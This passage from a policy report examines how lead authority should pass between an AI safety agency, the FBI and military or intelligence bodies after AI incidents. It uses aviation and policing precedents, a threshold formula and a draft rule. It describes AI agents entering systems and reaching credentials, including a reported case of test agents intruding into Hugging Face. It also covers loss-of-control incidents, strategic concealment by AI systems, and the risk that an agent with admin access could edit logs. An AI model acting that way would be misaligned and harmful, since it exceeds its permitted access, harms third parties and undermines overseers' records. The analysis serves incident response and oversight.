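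A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the file since the technician copied it. A dishonest employee, or an AI agent with administrator access, could have edited the log before then, so investigators should compare the log with records from the supplier and the cloud company. A gap in the chain of custody does not usually keep evidence out of an American court, but it helps a defence lawyer cast doubt on that evidence.

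### The decision and the written notice

Once the evidence is safe, a named official decides whether to transfer the lead. The rule should also name a deputy, because a break-in may happen at night when the official is unavailable. The official should hear both agencies and then transfer the case, refuse, or postpone the decision until specific evidence arrives. In West, Texas, ATF treated the case as criminal from the start without such a decision, as the 2001 agreement allowed. This step has failed if detectives control the witnesses and nobody can produce a signed decision.

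The official should then send both agencies a written notice explaining the reasons for the transfer, which the NTSB–FBI rule does not require. One page would be enough to state the facts that met the trigger, the evidence and systems the transfer covers, when it takes effect, the powers the safety agency keeps and the date of the first review. Any secret reasons could go in an annex for a safety official with a security clearance to read. If the notice only repeats the wording of the rule, nobody can later tell whether the facts behind the transfer have changed.

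### The handover meeting

Each agency's lead investigators should meet within hours of the notice. The NTSB's practice at accident scenes, described in its *Certification of Party Representative*, is a useful model. Everyone signs a roster at an opening meeting, and there is a progress meeting at the end of most working days. Insurers and people managing lawsuits may not take part. Each group of investigators signs a common set of field notes, and a member who disagrees signs anyway and writes down the objection.

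At an AI handover, the safety agency would bring an inventory of the evidence with its digital fingerprints, a list of unfinished leads, a list of passwords that may still work and a record of any promises it had made to witnesses. The developer's engineers could explain the system and then leave. The lead official from each agency would sign the inventory and note anything they disputed. A signed record like this might have settled the argument in West over what the agencies had agreed.

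The meeting should also assign the remaining work. In the freight company's case, the FBI would trace the email's sender while the safety agency tested the model and looked for other companies at risk. The agencies should coordinate interviews so that the engineer does not face the same questions twice from people with different powers. They are most likely to forget to notify other operators, since doing so does not help the criminal case.

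### What the FBI may receive

After a serious accident, the US armed forces may run a legal investigation as well as a safety investigation. The legal one gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) prohibits the same people from conducting both.

Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. The witness's statement, and anything derived from it, then becomes "privileged", so the armed forces may use it only to prevent accidents. The investigators' own analysis is privileged too. The legal investigators can have other facts, documents and physical evidence, which are not privileged.

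An investigator must make the promise of confidentiality explicitly, keep a record of it and offer it only to witnesses who would not otherwise cooperate fully. It covers only what the witness tells the safety investigator, so if the witness tells a detective the same story, the detective can use it. A false statement loses all protection under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021). Civilian agencies can also make such promises. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promise of confidentiality* sets almost the same terms for a board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites.

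If military safety investigators discover that criminal conduct helped cause an accident, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the criminal investigators and the authority that ordered the safety investigation. That authority decides whether the safety investigation continues. In the Air Force, a criminal investigation takes precedence until it has ruled out a crime as a possible cause. Stopping the whole safety investigation would be dangerous after an AI incident, because other companies may be running the same agent. It would be better to stop only the interview that raised the suspicion and keep testing the model.

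In the freight company's case, the FBI would receive the log, the email, the settings and a list of people with access. It would not receive the engineer's confidential explanation of why he left the password in the folder, though the FBI could ask him for it. Because the privilege extends to anything derived from a confidential statement, the safety agency should copy the records before it interviews anyone. The timestamps would then show that the evidence did not come from the engineer's interview.

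The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution makes this separation more important because it protects people, but not companies, from having to give testimony that could incriminate them. The engineer can refuse to explain the log, but the freight company cannot use the amendment to withhold it. A Department of the Air Force pamphlet explains that the NTSB can subpoena a witness but cannot make him incriminate himself. If he talks, his statement is not privileged, and the relevant parts go into the public record.

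The government can force a witness to answer by granting immunity. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors may then use neither the testimony nor anything derived from it, and they must prove that their evidence came from elsewhere, which can be very hard. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given to Congress under immunity.

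A statement can also count as compelled if the employee was threatened with dismissal, as the Supreme Court held in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), a case about police officers. The rule normally applies to government employers. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York applied it to Deutsche Bank, because the government had in effect directed the bank's internal investigation. An AI developer will often be the first to interview its staff. If the FBI tells it whom to question and the company threatens to fire anyone who refuses, prosecutors may be unable to use the answers. FBI agents on the case should therefore stay out of these interviews and not read the transcripts.

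The argument for the privilege, as in Annex 13, is that it encourages candour. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* warns that investigators, as well as witnesses, will hold back if they doubt the promise of confidentiality. This is the opinion of people who rely on the system, not a measured effect, but the reasoning is plausible. An engineer who sees the FBI receive a colleague's confidential statement will probably say less after the next incident.

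The argument against confidentiality is that it can shelter serious wrongdoing. Aviation principles in *Protection of Safety Information Sources* would let national law remove the protection when there is evidence of intent to cause damage, recklessness or gross negligence. But an engineer cannot know beforehand whether a prosecutor will call his mistake gross negligence. The military approach seems better for AI because detectives still get the records and can question witnesses themselves, and anyone who lies loses the protection.

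### What may not come back

The safety agency may learn little from the criminal investigation after a transfer. Federal prosecutors often work with a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear evidence in private, can demand documents and testimony, and decide whether to bring serious charges. Federal rules bar jurors, prosecutors and the officials who assist them from revealing what happens before the grand jury, although witnesses may describe their own testimony.

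A judge can allow disclosure of grand jury material in connection with another court case, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that a tax audit did not qualify. A safety investigation probably would not qualify either. Prosecutors may share foreign intelligence from a grand jury with intelligence and defence officials, and may warn other officials about threats such as sabotage or terrorism. An intelligence agency could therefore see testimony about a faulty AI agent that the safety agency could not see.

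A company's log does not usually become secret just because a grand jury has subpoenaed it, but courts differ, and a cautious prosecutor may refuse to share it. The safety agency can avoid the problem by getting its own copy from the company before the first subpoena. The transfer notice should confirm that the agency may keep and use that copy.

Classified evidence may go only to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. A safety agency should have a few staff with clearances. If an intercepted message showed that a foreign service wrote the hidden text, they could stop their colleagues from publishing the wrong cause, though they could not explain why to anyone without a clearance. The intelligence agency could also write an unclassified summary that leaves out its source. Without cleared staff or such a summary, the safety agency may publish a report that other officials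 know to be wrong.

### Urgent warnings

An AI safety agency should be able to warn people before its own investigation or the other authority's ends, as the NTSB did when it issued its fuel tank recommendations while the FBI was still investigating TWA 800. The 2001 agreement let the Chemical Safety Board send interim safety bulletins to industry, although the board had to coordinate its public statements with ATF as far as possible.

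For an AI incident, the safety agency could send the FBI a draft of the warning and allow it two hours to request changes. The warning would tell operators which permissions to switch off and how to check their own logs. Whether to include the exact wording of the hidden text is harder to decide, because security staff may need it to search their email. The agency could give it to developers and security companies in confidence and leave it out of the public version.

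Developers will want to send their own warnings. Under the NTSB's rules, a manufacturer that needs to alert its customers to a matter under investigation must first show the investigator in charge a draft and get permission. An AI developer could follow the same procedure, provided that somebody is on duty at night to answer. Once investigators understand a break-in, warnings need to reach operators before they suffer the same one.

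### The public statement

The two agencies should announce the transfer together. The statement should name the new lead agency, give the facts they have confirmed and say that the safety investigation continues. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* tells companies to leave news about the investigation to the Board. As a rule of thumb, a company may say anything it could have said the day before the accident. An AI developer could therefore describe what its agent normally does, but should not say that the model worked properly.

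ATF's announcement about the West explosion, made three years afterwards, shows the harm a poor statement can do. On 11 May 2016 the agency said that somebody had set the fire deliberately. The agent in charge would not discuss specifics and said he did not know the motive because investigators had not spoken to whoever was responsible (Silver, 2016). The investigation had cost $2 million by then (KERA News, 2016). ATF had conducted more than 400 interviews, examined the scene, studied photographs and videos, and run tests at its fire laboratory. It said it had tested and eliminated every viable accidental or natural cause, and repeated this when it renewed its offer of a $50,000 reward (ATF, 2023).

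Critics objected to this reasoning by elimination, which fire investigators call "negative corpus". *West Fertilizer* (Barab, 2023) quotes guidance from the National Fire Protection Association that the method is unscientific and "should not be used". The method gives the right answer only if investigators have thought of every possible cause and correctly ruled out all but one. ATF says it has proof of arson but will not describe it while the case is open, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

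Jordan Barab was the second most senior official at OSHA, the workplace safety agency, when ATF made its announcement. In Texas Public Radio's *New Details Emerge About The Federal Fallout Of The 2013 Explosion* (2021), he says ATF refused to brief OSHA or the White House on the finding. The Trump administration later rolled back new chemical safety rules, and Barab says the arson finding was its main justification. He had led OSHA's review of chemical safety policy, so he was partly defending his own work. But his safety argument holds whether or not he is right about the arson. Fertiliser in fireproof bins under sprinklers should not explode in a fire, and the company in West had wooden bins and no sprinklers.

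Both mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI. Investigators who find no faulty setting, and cannot make the agent misbehave again, may conclude that a hacker must have steered it. But an agent's behaviour varies so much that failing to reproduce the misbehaviour is weak evidence of a hack. And if the agencies announce an attack without mentioning the password in the shared folder, other companies may see no reason to check their own shared folders.

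## Returning the lead when the evidence changes

A safety agency that hands over a case on early evidence needs a way to get it back if that evidence weakens. The NTSB–FBI rule has no procedure for this. After a handover, the safety investigation can stall for years, as it did after Egypt passed the case of the EgyptAir Flight 804 crash to prosecutors.

### EgyptAir Flight 804

On 19 May 2016, an EgyptAir Airbus A320 flying from Paris to Cairo crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all 66 people on board. Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, led the safety investigation under Annex 13. France took part as the country of design, and its accident investigation bureau, the BEA, repaired the damaged flight recorders in its laboratory.

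The cockpit recorder picked up a hissing sound. Six seconds later the co-pilot called "Fire, fire", and then the captain shouted for an extinguisher. A smoke alarm went off in a lavatory 44 seconds after the co-pilot's call, and another in the electronics bay 46 seconds after that. Several computers failed, and both recorders stopped within five minutes of the first hiss. There had clearly been a fire, but investigators disagreed about what started it.

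On 28 November 2016, prosecutors sent the safety investigators a forensic report that identified traces of the explosive TNT in 23 samples from the remains of 18 victims, according to the Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate's *EgyptAir A320 Aircraft crash in the Mediterranean* (2024). The investigators concluded that there was a criminal suspicion of unlawful interference and sent the prosecutors a technical report. In December they announced the finding and said they had therefore transferred the file, under Egyptian law, to the Attorney General, who would now be responsible for the investigation. Annex 13 required them only to inform the security authorities.

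The transfer was defensible. Explosive traces on so many victims would easily amount to a reasonable indication of a crime, as similar traces would have after TWA 800. But the safety investigation then stopped. The BEA said in *Safety investigation into Airbus A320 accident, registered SU-GCC and operated by EgyptAir* (2018) that it had proposed further work on the debris and recordings, but that as far as it knew nobody had followed this up. The technical evidence, including what the BEA had supplied, was now under judicial protection.

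In May 2017 French investigators said there were no traces of explosives on the remains of the French victims, according to The New Arab's *Fire likely cause of 2016 EgyptAir crash*. A year later the BEA met Egypt's Attorney General. Egyptian officials said they had established that the crash was a malicious act, so only the judicial authorities had jurisdiction. The BEA disagreed publicly on 6 July 2018, saying it thought the most likely explanation was a cockpit fire that had spread rapidly. It offered to resume work if Egypt restarted the safety investigation. The Independent noted that investigators rarely comment in public on a case that another country is leading. The BEA had no formal way to record its dissent, because Annex 13 provides for dissent in the final report and Egypt had not published one.

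Meanwhile, the accident theory gained support in a French criminal investigation. In June 2021, three experts told investigators that oxygen from the co-pilot's mask had fed an uncontrolled fire, according to Africanews' *Cockpit fire to blame for EgyptAir crash* (2022).

By late 2023 the Egyptian safety committee was receiving evidence again. The BEA sent it a study of oxygen-fed cockpit fires, and on 28 November, seven years after the forensic report, the prosecutors issued a memorandum endorsing the TNT finding. Egypt published its final report on 29 October 2024, as BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320 registered SU-GCC operated by Egyptair* records. It had taken more than eight years, although international rules call for a report within one. The report concluded that explosive material in the galley behind the cockpit had started the fire and damaged the oxygen system.

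Neither side has proved its case. The BEA could not determine what ignited the fire or whether it started before the oxygen leak. Egypt's investigators replied, fairly, that leaking oxygen does not catch fire by itself. But the bomb theory has larger gaps. The BEA objected that a cockpit microphone would normally pick up an explosion in the galley, and that Egypt had identified no such sound. Experts appointed by the prosecutors swabbed wreckage from around the galley and found no explosives. They suggested that time on the seabed might explain this, yet some of the positive samples had been in the same sea for five weeks. Residue may last longer on human remains than on exposed metal, so this objection isn't decisive.

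The delay did harm whether a bomb or a fault started the fire, because airlines needed the fire-safety findings in either case. Three of the Egyptian report's four recommendations concern how oxygen-fed fires spread, how well extinguishers work and the design of the emergency knob on the oxygen mask. In the BEA's tests, the type of extinguisher carried in the cockpit could not put out an oxygen-fed fire, and using it reduced visibility almost to zero.

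When the safety investigators resumed work, they also inherited the prosecutors' TNT finding. The BEA complained that the investigators never questioned this finding and assumed it in every scenario. The Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate answered that French experts had attended the tests and agreed to a second, more sensitive one, which confirmed the result. According to the BEA, those experts were only observers and thought the results inconclusive. An agency that takes back an AI case should therefore receive the raw evidence behind the transfer and be free to reject the other agency's conclusions from it.

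### Deaths at work in England and Wales

British police and safety regulators pass cases in both directions under a protocol that dates from 1998. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety, lists the signatories in *Work-related Deaths*. They include police chiefs, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), fire chiefs, local government, and the rail and nuclear regulators. The protocol's word for the lead is "primacy".

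The threshold for involving police is low. According to HSE, they investigate whenever there is "an indication" that someone may have committed manslaughter or another crime outside health and safety law. The NTSB–FBI rule is worded similarly but has the opposite default. *Work-related Deaths Protocol*, a practical guide, explains that police take the lead at the start and keep it until they have dealt with any suspicion.

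Suppose a scaffold collapses and kills a roofer. A senior police officer takes charge of the site and works with an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from the first day. If detectives find too little evidence that a serious crime caused the death, the police and HSE agree that HSE will take over. If the inspector later finds an email in which a director refused to pay for repairs he knew were urgent, she takes it to the police, who can take the lead again. The Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to bring a manslaughter charge.

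An inquest can reopen the question after both agencies have finished. A coroner, an independent judicial officer, examines in public how the person died. The coroner cannot convict anyone, but new evidence or a conclusion of unlawful killing may lead police, regulators and prosecutors to look at the case again. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that an inquest may reach that conclusion on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. An inquest can therefore disagree with an earlier decision to drop a case.

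The possibility of an inquest can also delay a regulator. A 2011 revision allowed HSE and other regulators to start a safety prosecution before the inquest, according to an internal HSE circular. Guidance from the National Liaison Committee (2011), which maintains the protocol, says this is generally inappropriate if the coroner does not want to wait for the prosecution to end, or if the inquest could take place soon without making a later trial unfair.

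Under Scotland's version, police also lead at first but usually hand over to the relevant regulator. Burness Paull's *New work-related deaths protocol agreed between Crown Office and regulators* says the latest revision drew on the investigation of the Stonehaven train derailment.

These transfers work partly because both agencies expect the case to go to court. HSE prosecutes companies and individuals, so a witness gains little protection when the case returns to it. An AI safety agency that relies on confidential interviews would have more trouble, because its witnesses would already have learned to be careful with detectives. The British arrangement also depends on police agreeing to give up the lead, which is easier when the agencies deal with each other regularly than it would be in the first famous AI case.

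### The Iranian Embassy siege

On 30 April 1980 six gunmen seized the Iranian Embassy in London and took 26 people hostage. The Metropolitan Police surrounded the building and negotiated for six days. On the evening of 5 May the gunmen pushed a hostage's body out of the door. The head of the Metropolitan Police asked for military help, and the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, authorised the use of the Special Air Service (SAS), an army special forces regiment. The next day Whitelaw told Parliament that he had done so once it was clear the gunmen had begun to carry out their threats (Hansard, 1980).

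At 7.07pm John Dellow, the senior police officer at the Iranian Embassy siege, signed a note giving Lieutenant Colonel Michael Rose of the SAS control and letting him decide when to order an assault. Forces News' *The Day The SAS Became Famous* describes how the army's rules of engagement were also set out in detail in a nearby operations room. Soldiers entered the building at 7.23pm. By 7.40pm they had freed the surviving hostages, and control went back to the police after 33 minutes with the army, according to the National Army Museum's *Iranian Embassy siege*.

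British forces on operations must stay under military command at all times, according to archived Ministry of Defence doctrine, so the police could not take command of the soldiers. A signed note was useful because it made clear who could order the assault and when the police had stopped being responsible for that decision.

The transfer was easy to reverse because the army had one task, and everyone could see when it was over. The police had also stayed at the scene throughout. Dellow and Rose had been working together for days, and the SAS had no part in the negotiations and no reason to keep the building. The police could still investigate what the army had done while it was in control. Detectives took over the crime scene, examined the soldiers' weapons and questioned the soldiers about whether their use of force had been lawful. Some former hostages said that two of the gunmen had tried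 to surrender before soldiers shot them, but an inquest jury found the killings justified.

Some transfers in AI incidents could work the same way. If a military unit takes the lead to disable a server abroad that is running a stolen model, the written order can end the unit's control when the server is offline. A transfer based on suspicion is harder to end. Doubt about who sent an email to the freight company's agent, for example, may fade over months without any event that settles the matter, so a rule for these cases needs a threshold for returning the lead.

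### How low the suspicion must fall

The basic threshold formula left out K, the harm done by the transfer itself. Each change of lead takes up staff time, interrupts interviews and gives a defence lawyer another handover to question. As before, p is the chance of an attack, M the harm of wrongly keeping a case and F the harm of wrongly handing one over.

While the safety agency leads, keeping the case has an expected cost of p × M, and transferring it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F + K. Transferring is better when

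p × M > (1 − p) × F + K

which rearranges to

p > (F + K) / (F + M).

Once the FBI leads, leaving the case there has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and returning it has an expected cost of p × M + K. Returning is better when

(1 − p) × F > p × M + K

which rearranges to

p < (F − K) / (F + M).

With M = 4, F = 1 and K = 0.5, the official should transfer the case when p rises above 30% and return it when p falls below 10%. Between those thresholds, the case stays with whoever has it. If switching carried no penalty (K = 0), both thresholds would be 20%.

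A heating thermostat has a similar gap so that the boiler does not switch on and off every minute. Suppose the estimate in the freight company's case moves to 22%, then 18%, 23% and 17% as laboratory results arrive. With a single threshold of 20%, the lead would change four times, causing a total harm of 2, twice that of a mistaken handover. Yet each change would avoid very little harm. At 23%, the expected harm is 0.92 if the official keeps the case and 0.77 if the FBI takes it, so switching would avoid 0.15 but add 0.5.

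The gap can also prevent a case from being returned when it should be. Suppose the coded text in the email raised p from 10% to 40%, and the FBI took over. A week later, technicians decode the text and find an advertising slogan, so p drops back to 10%. Because the case returns only when p is *below* 10%, it stays with the FBI even though the reason for transferring it no longer holds.

Returning the case to the safety agency would take further evidence, such as notes showing that the agent already planned to enter the supplier's server before it opened the email. If such notes are three times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the odds of attack to accident fall from 1:9 to 1:27, and p is about 4%. The rule could instead require the return of any case whose original grounds no longer hold. At exactly 10%, both choices have the same expected loss, so such a clause would do no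 harm in this example.

Making transfers easier is a better remedy. If both agencies have copies of the evidence and the safety agency never stopped investigating, K might be only 0.1. The thresholds would then be 22% and 18%, and the case would go back as soon as the slogan came to light. If K rose to 1, the return threshold would be zero, and the case would stay with the FBI even if everyone agreed there had been no attack. A sealed judicial file like the one in the EgyptAir case raises K, because the safety investigators may have to start again.

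M and F also change during an investigation, because only future harm should count. Once the supplier locks the intruder out, M might fall to 1. With F and K unchanged, the thresholds become 75% and 25%, so the lead on a case at 24% should return to the safety agency even though nobody has learned anything new about the cause.

Changes in F can weaken the argument for returning the lead. If the engineer has already stopped talking for good, taking the case from the FBI will not undo that. If the remaining F is 0.6 and M is still 4, the return threshold falls from 10% to about 2%. The longer a mistaken transfer lasts, the more of its damage is permanent and the weaker the argument for reversing it, so an early review is more useful than a late one.

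### Making someone look again

Thresholds work only if someone recalculates p. The lead agency also holds the evidence, and it may have told the public that there was an attack. A rule can force a reassessment in four ways, each with its own opponents.

| Device | What it costs | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer expires unless an official renews it | Paperwork in every case, and a risk that the lead lapses during an operation | The FBI, which would have to keep justifying its position |
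| An official reviews the transfer on fixed dates | Senior staff time, even when nothing has changed | Busy officials, and any who would have to admit a mistake |
| The safety agency may petition for the case | Time spent arguing, and a written dispute that may reach a defence lawyer | Prosecutors |
| An outside arbiter decides | Delay, and the need for someone with both a security clearance and technical knowledge | The Justice Department and the intelligence agencies |

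If the lead expires on a set date, the agency that wants to keep it must justify an extension. American wiretap orders work this way. They last at most 30 days, and investigators who want longer must justify it to a judge again. But renewal can become a habit when the official who renews a power also benefits from it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Presidents renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

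An official deciding whether to renew the FBI's lead should use the 10% return threshold rather than the 30% transfer threshold. Under the transfer threshold, a case at 22% would go back to the safety agency, with an expected loss of 1.38 including the switch, compared with 0.78 if it stayed with the FBI. However, almost any lingering suspicion will meet the 10% threshold. Requiring the official to list what investigators have learned since the last renewal would make it harder to repeat the old reasons.

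Fixed reviews are safer during an attack because the lead does not move if someone misses a date, but this also makes them easier to ignore afterwards. The 1976 law also required both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and for about four decades neither held a vote. A review date needs a consequence, such as automatic notice to an inspector general when it passes.

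A right to petition would have helped the safety investigators in the EgyptAir case. The BEA got a meeting, but the Attorney General did not have to test its evidence or give a reasoned answer that anyone could appeal. An AI rule could let the safety agency petition whenever it has new evidence, and require a written reply within days. Prosecutors could seriously object that they must disclose evidence that helps a defendant, and a government agency's argument that no attack took place could help one a great deal. But if the argument is sound, the defendant should have it. The safety agency would also need continued access to the evidence, or it would have nothing new to put in a petition.

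An outside arbiter is the best way to keep an agency from judging its own case. The British coroner comes close, although an inquest cannot itself order a change of lead. In the United States, the arbiter could be a retired judge with a security clearance, advised by a specialist who works for neither agency. The Justice Department would argue that an outsider should not control a criminal investigation. If the arbiter decided only who leads, that would meet much of the objection, because the FBI could keep its case open after losing priority. Arbitration would still be too slow for the first days of an incident. OpenAI came forward within five days of Hugging Face's announcement that it had reported a crime.

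For most AI incidents, the best starting point seems to be a short expiry period on the transferred lead, with a petition available if the evidence changes sooner and an arbiter for disputes the agencies cannot settle. The period could pause while the FBI or the armed forces are carrying out an operation to stop an attack, as long as someone outside the operation confirms it is still going on.

The safety agency may not want a case back. After several months its staff have other work, the witnesses have lawyers, and a public finding of "no attack" would embarrass colleagues whose help it will need next time. If the FBI's lead expires automatically, the agency doesn't have to overcome this reluctance and petition for the case, which comes back unless the FBI can give a reason to keep it.

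## A draft rule for AI incidents, tested on real cases

No published proposal for AI incidents appears to cover every step from choosing a default lead agency to returning a case. Most focus on the earlier problem of getting anyone to investigate at all.

### What others have proposed

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for an NTSB-style investigator in September 2026, with conditions to protect developers, Common Dreams reports. Investigations would open "only upon clear triggers" and stay within the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could have priority to avoid duplication. The triggers cover when to open a case but not when to hand it to another agency. Giving one agency priority also raises the question of whether it would keep that priority once the FBI suspected a crime.

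Other calls that summer also aimed to start an inquiry. Arnold asked for mandatory reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" at an event in August, according to the institute's website, LawAI. A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with help from independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

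The most detailed scheme is an older one from Ortega (2025), *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a powerful model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not endanger national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in this case counts as an incident, and the developer has 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency coordinates containment, investigates the cause with access to the model, and can order developers to change their safeguards.

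Ortega's definition works well as a trigger for reporting because nobody has to judge intent. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this problem and would address it by having the agency review the documents in advance.

In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to prepare a phishing attack on an electricity grid company's staff. The agency warns the company, passes the culprit's details to police and begins studying the cause 20 days after the first report. The example doesn't cover what happens if police want control of the developer's logs during those 20 days. The agency would also be responder, investigator and regulator, whereas the NTSB can only recommend changes and the FAA makes the rules. An engineer may be less candid with a body that can impose new rules on her employer. The scheme applies only to publicly released models,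 so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, most of which an internal prototype carried out.

Two other works deal with loss of control, meaning cases where people can no longer restrain an AI system. One is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that developers write and practise escalation protocols.

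Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, does offer thresholds, but for containment. If control is lost by accident, automatic "circuit breakers" should cut systems off and allow a quick restart, like those that halt stock trading when prices collapse. If an AI system is actively working against people, officials should escalate in steps, with more senior approval at each one. The threshold for each measure should be roughly the amount of damage the measure would do. Officials should keep the measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The framework leaves out detection and verification, so it would not help an official decide in the first hour which of these two cases she had.

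| Proposal | Trigger for moving the lead | Standard of proof | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | None | None | None |
| Ortega | None, though police receive details of a suspect | Left for later research | None |
| Somani and colleagues | None among the recommendations | None among the recommendations | None among the recommendations |
| Gruetzemacher | None | Very high confidence before shutting down critical infrastructure | For containment measures only |

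The gap partly reflects how researchers divide the subject. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, which are the ones most likely to involve a security agency.

### An illustrative rule

The illustrative rule below combines precedents from aviation, cybersecurity, shipping and British policing. It is written for the United States and assumes that Congress has created a civilian AI safety agency with investigative powers like the NTSB's.

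1. *Default lead.* Anyone who operates or develops an AI system, and any federal agency, must tell the safety agency within 24 hours of learning that the system's actions caused or nearly caused serious harm. The safety agency leads the investigation until an official moves the lead.
2. *Preservation.* From the first report, the developer, the operator and their cloud companies keep the model version, transcripts, logs and settings. If the safety agency or the FBI suspects an attack, it tells the other within two hours, and both receive copies of the evidence.
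3. *Police lead.* The FBI takes over if specific facts indicate at least a one-in-four chance that a person aimed the AI system at the victim, or at others like it. It makes no difference whether that person worked for the operator.
4. *Intelligence lead.* An intelligence agency may lead operations abroad if a foreign state was probably responsible, analysts hold that view with at least moderate confidence, and no civilian agency can reach the source of the attack. The lead at home does not change.
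5. *Military lead.* The armed forces may lead an operation to stop a continuing attack if analysts have high confidence about which system is doing the damage, who is directing it and for which state. The president must sign an order that states when the operation ends.
6. *Decision and reasons.* The national cyber director, a White House official, decides on any transfer to the FBI or an intelligence agency within six hours of a request. The director hears both agencies and gives them a page of written reasons. Until the director decides, the lead stays where it is.
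7. *Expiry.* A transferred lead lapses after 14 days unless the director renews it and lists what investigators have learned since the last decision. The clock stops during an operation to halt an attack.
8. *Return.* The FBI gives the lead back once the chance that a person aimed the system falls below 15%. Throughout, the safety agency keeps its copies, may interview staff and may publish warnings after allowing the lead agency two hours to ask for cuts.

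The transfer formula gives a threshold of 25% and the return formula gives 15% if missing an attack does four times as much harm as a mistaken handover, and each change of lead does a quarter as much harm as a mistaken handover. A fuller rule would set higher thresholds once every victim has locked the intruder out.

### Objections to each clause

A default lead agency is useless unless someone reports the incident to it. Companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Helen Toner, head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell even a government body about the Hugging Face intrusion. California officials said the case fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier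 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, as GovAI points out.

The 24-hour duty deals with the missing call, but there is still no agency to act as the default lead. The closest US candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the White House to set clear roles for responding to automated AI research. Even with that money, CAISI would need legal power to compel evidence, because otherwise it would depend on the developer's goodwill.

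The preservation clause fills a gap in state law. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that states require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. But an AI company's logs contain many other people's conversations, and a clause that sends copies to the FBI on suspicion alone could let agents read material that would otherwise require a warrant. The best solution is for a custodian to hold the FBI's copy under seal until the owner consents or a court approves. This preserves the evidence and delays investigators by a day or so.

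The police trigger depends on records that the suspect often controls and could edit. A trigger based on visible behaviour would avoid this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by how widespread and harmful they are. Its fourth level includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, and its fifth is a fundamental breakdown of control. Such a scale would help an agency decide how many people to alert urgently, but it is a poor guide to who should lead the response, because a severe malfunction with no human culprit needs engineers more than detectives.

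The intelligence clause sets a standard that outsiders cannot check. An agency that wants the lead can claim moderate confidence, and the director may have no independent basis for disputing it. Limiting the agency to operations abroad reduces the damage from a false claim but doesn't make the claim easier to test.

Speed is the main argument against the military clause. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Establishing three facts with high confidence could take weeks. But stopping a system is a separate task from leading the response. Automatic cut-offs can act in seconds under civilian control, and the developer can shut down its own machines without anyone's permission. The clause would be too slow only where the attack comes from computers that no civilian can reach. In that case, a president would probably act without it,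 as American presidents have often done in emergencies.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The Principals Committee could test the analysts' three findings before the president signed.

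Having the national cyber director decide avoids the conflict of interest in the NTSB–FBI rule, under which the Attorney General decides whether the FBI takes over an investigation and also supervises the FBI. But the director works for the president, so an administration friendly to one developer could keep criminal investigators away from it or send them to a competitor. An independent official would be harder to influence, but would know less about secret intelligence and might be harder to reach in the middle of the night.

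A defence lawyer may obtain the written reasons and quote every doubt in them, so officials will learn to write as little as possible. A form that requires particular facts would limit this.

Two weeks is a short time to investigate foreign spies. The FBI would often have to justify itself before it had received its first records from abroad, and a director facing dozens of renewals would stop reading them. The return test has a different weakness, because the developer is often best placed to lower the estimated chance of an attack and would usually rather deal with a safety agency than with the FBI. A case should therefore not move on a developer's statement until someone else has checked it.

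### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Suppose it did so on the morning of 16 July, the day it announced the intrusion publicly, and the police passed the report to the FBI at once.

| Time after the call | What officials know | Who leads |
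|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An AI agent of unknown origin entered the company's systems and reached credentials | Safety agency, in theory |
| Hour 2 | The FBI tells the safety agency, and both ask for copies of Hugging Face's records | Safety agency |
| Hour 8 | Nobody has an innocent explanation, so the director finds more than a one-in-four chance that a person aimed the agent | FBI |
| Day 5 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own and were taking a test | FBI, while investigators check |
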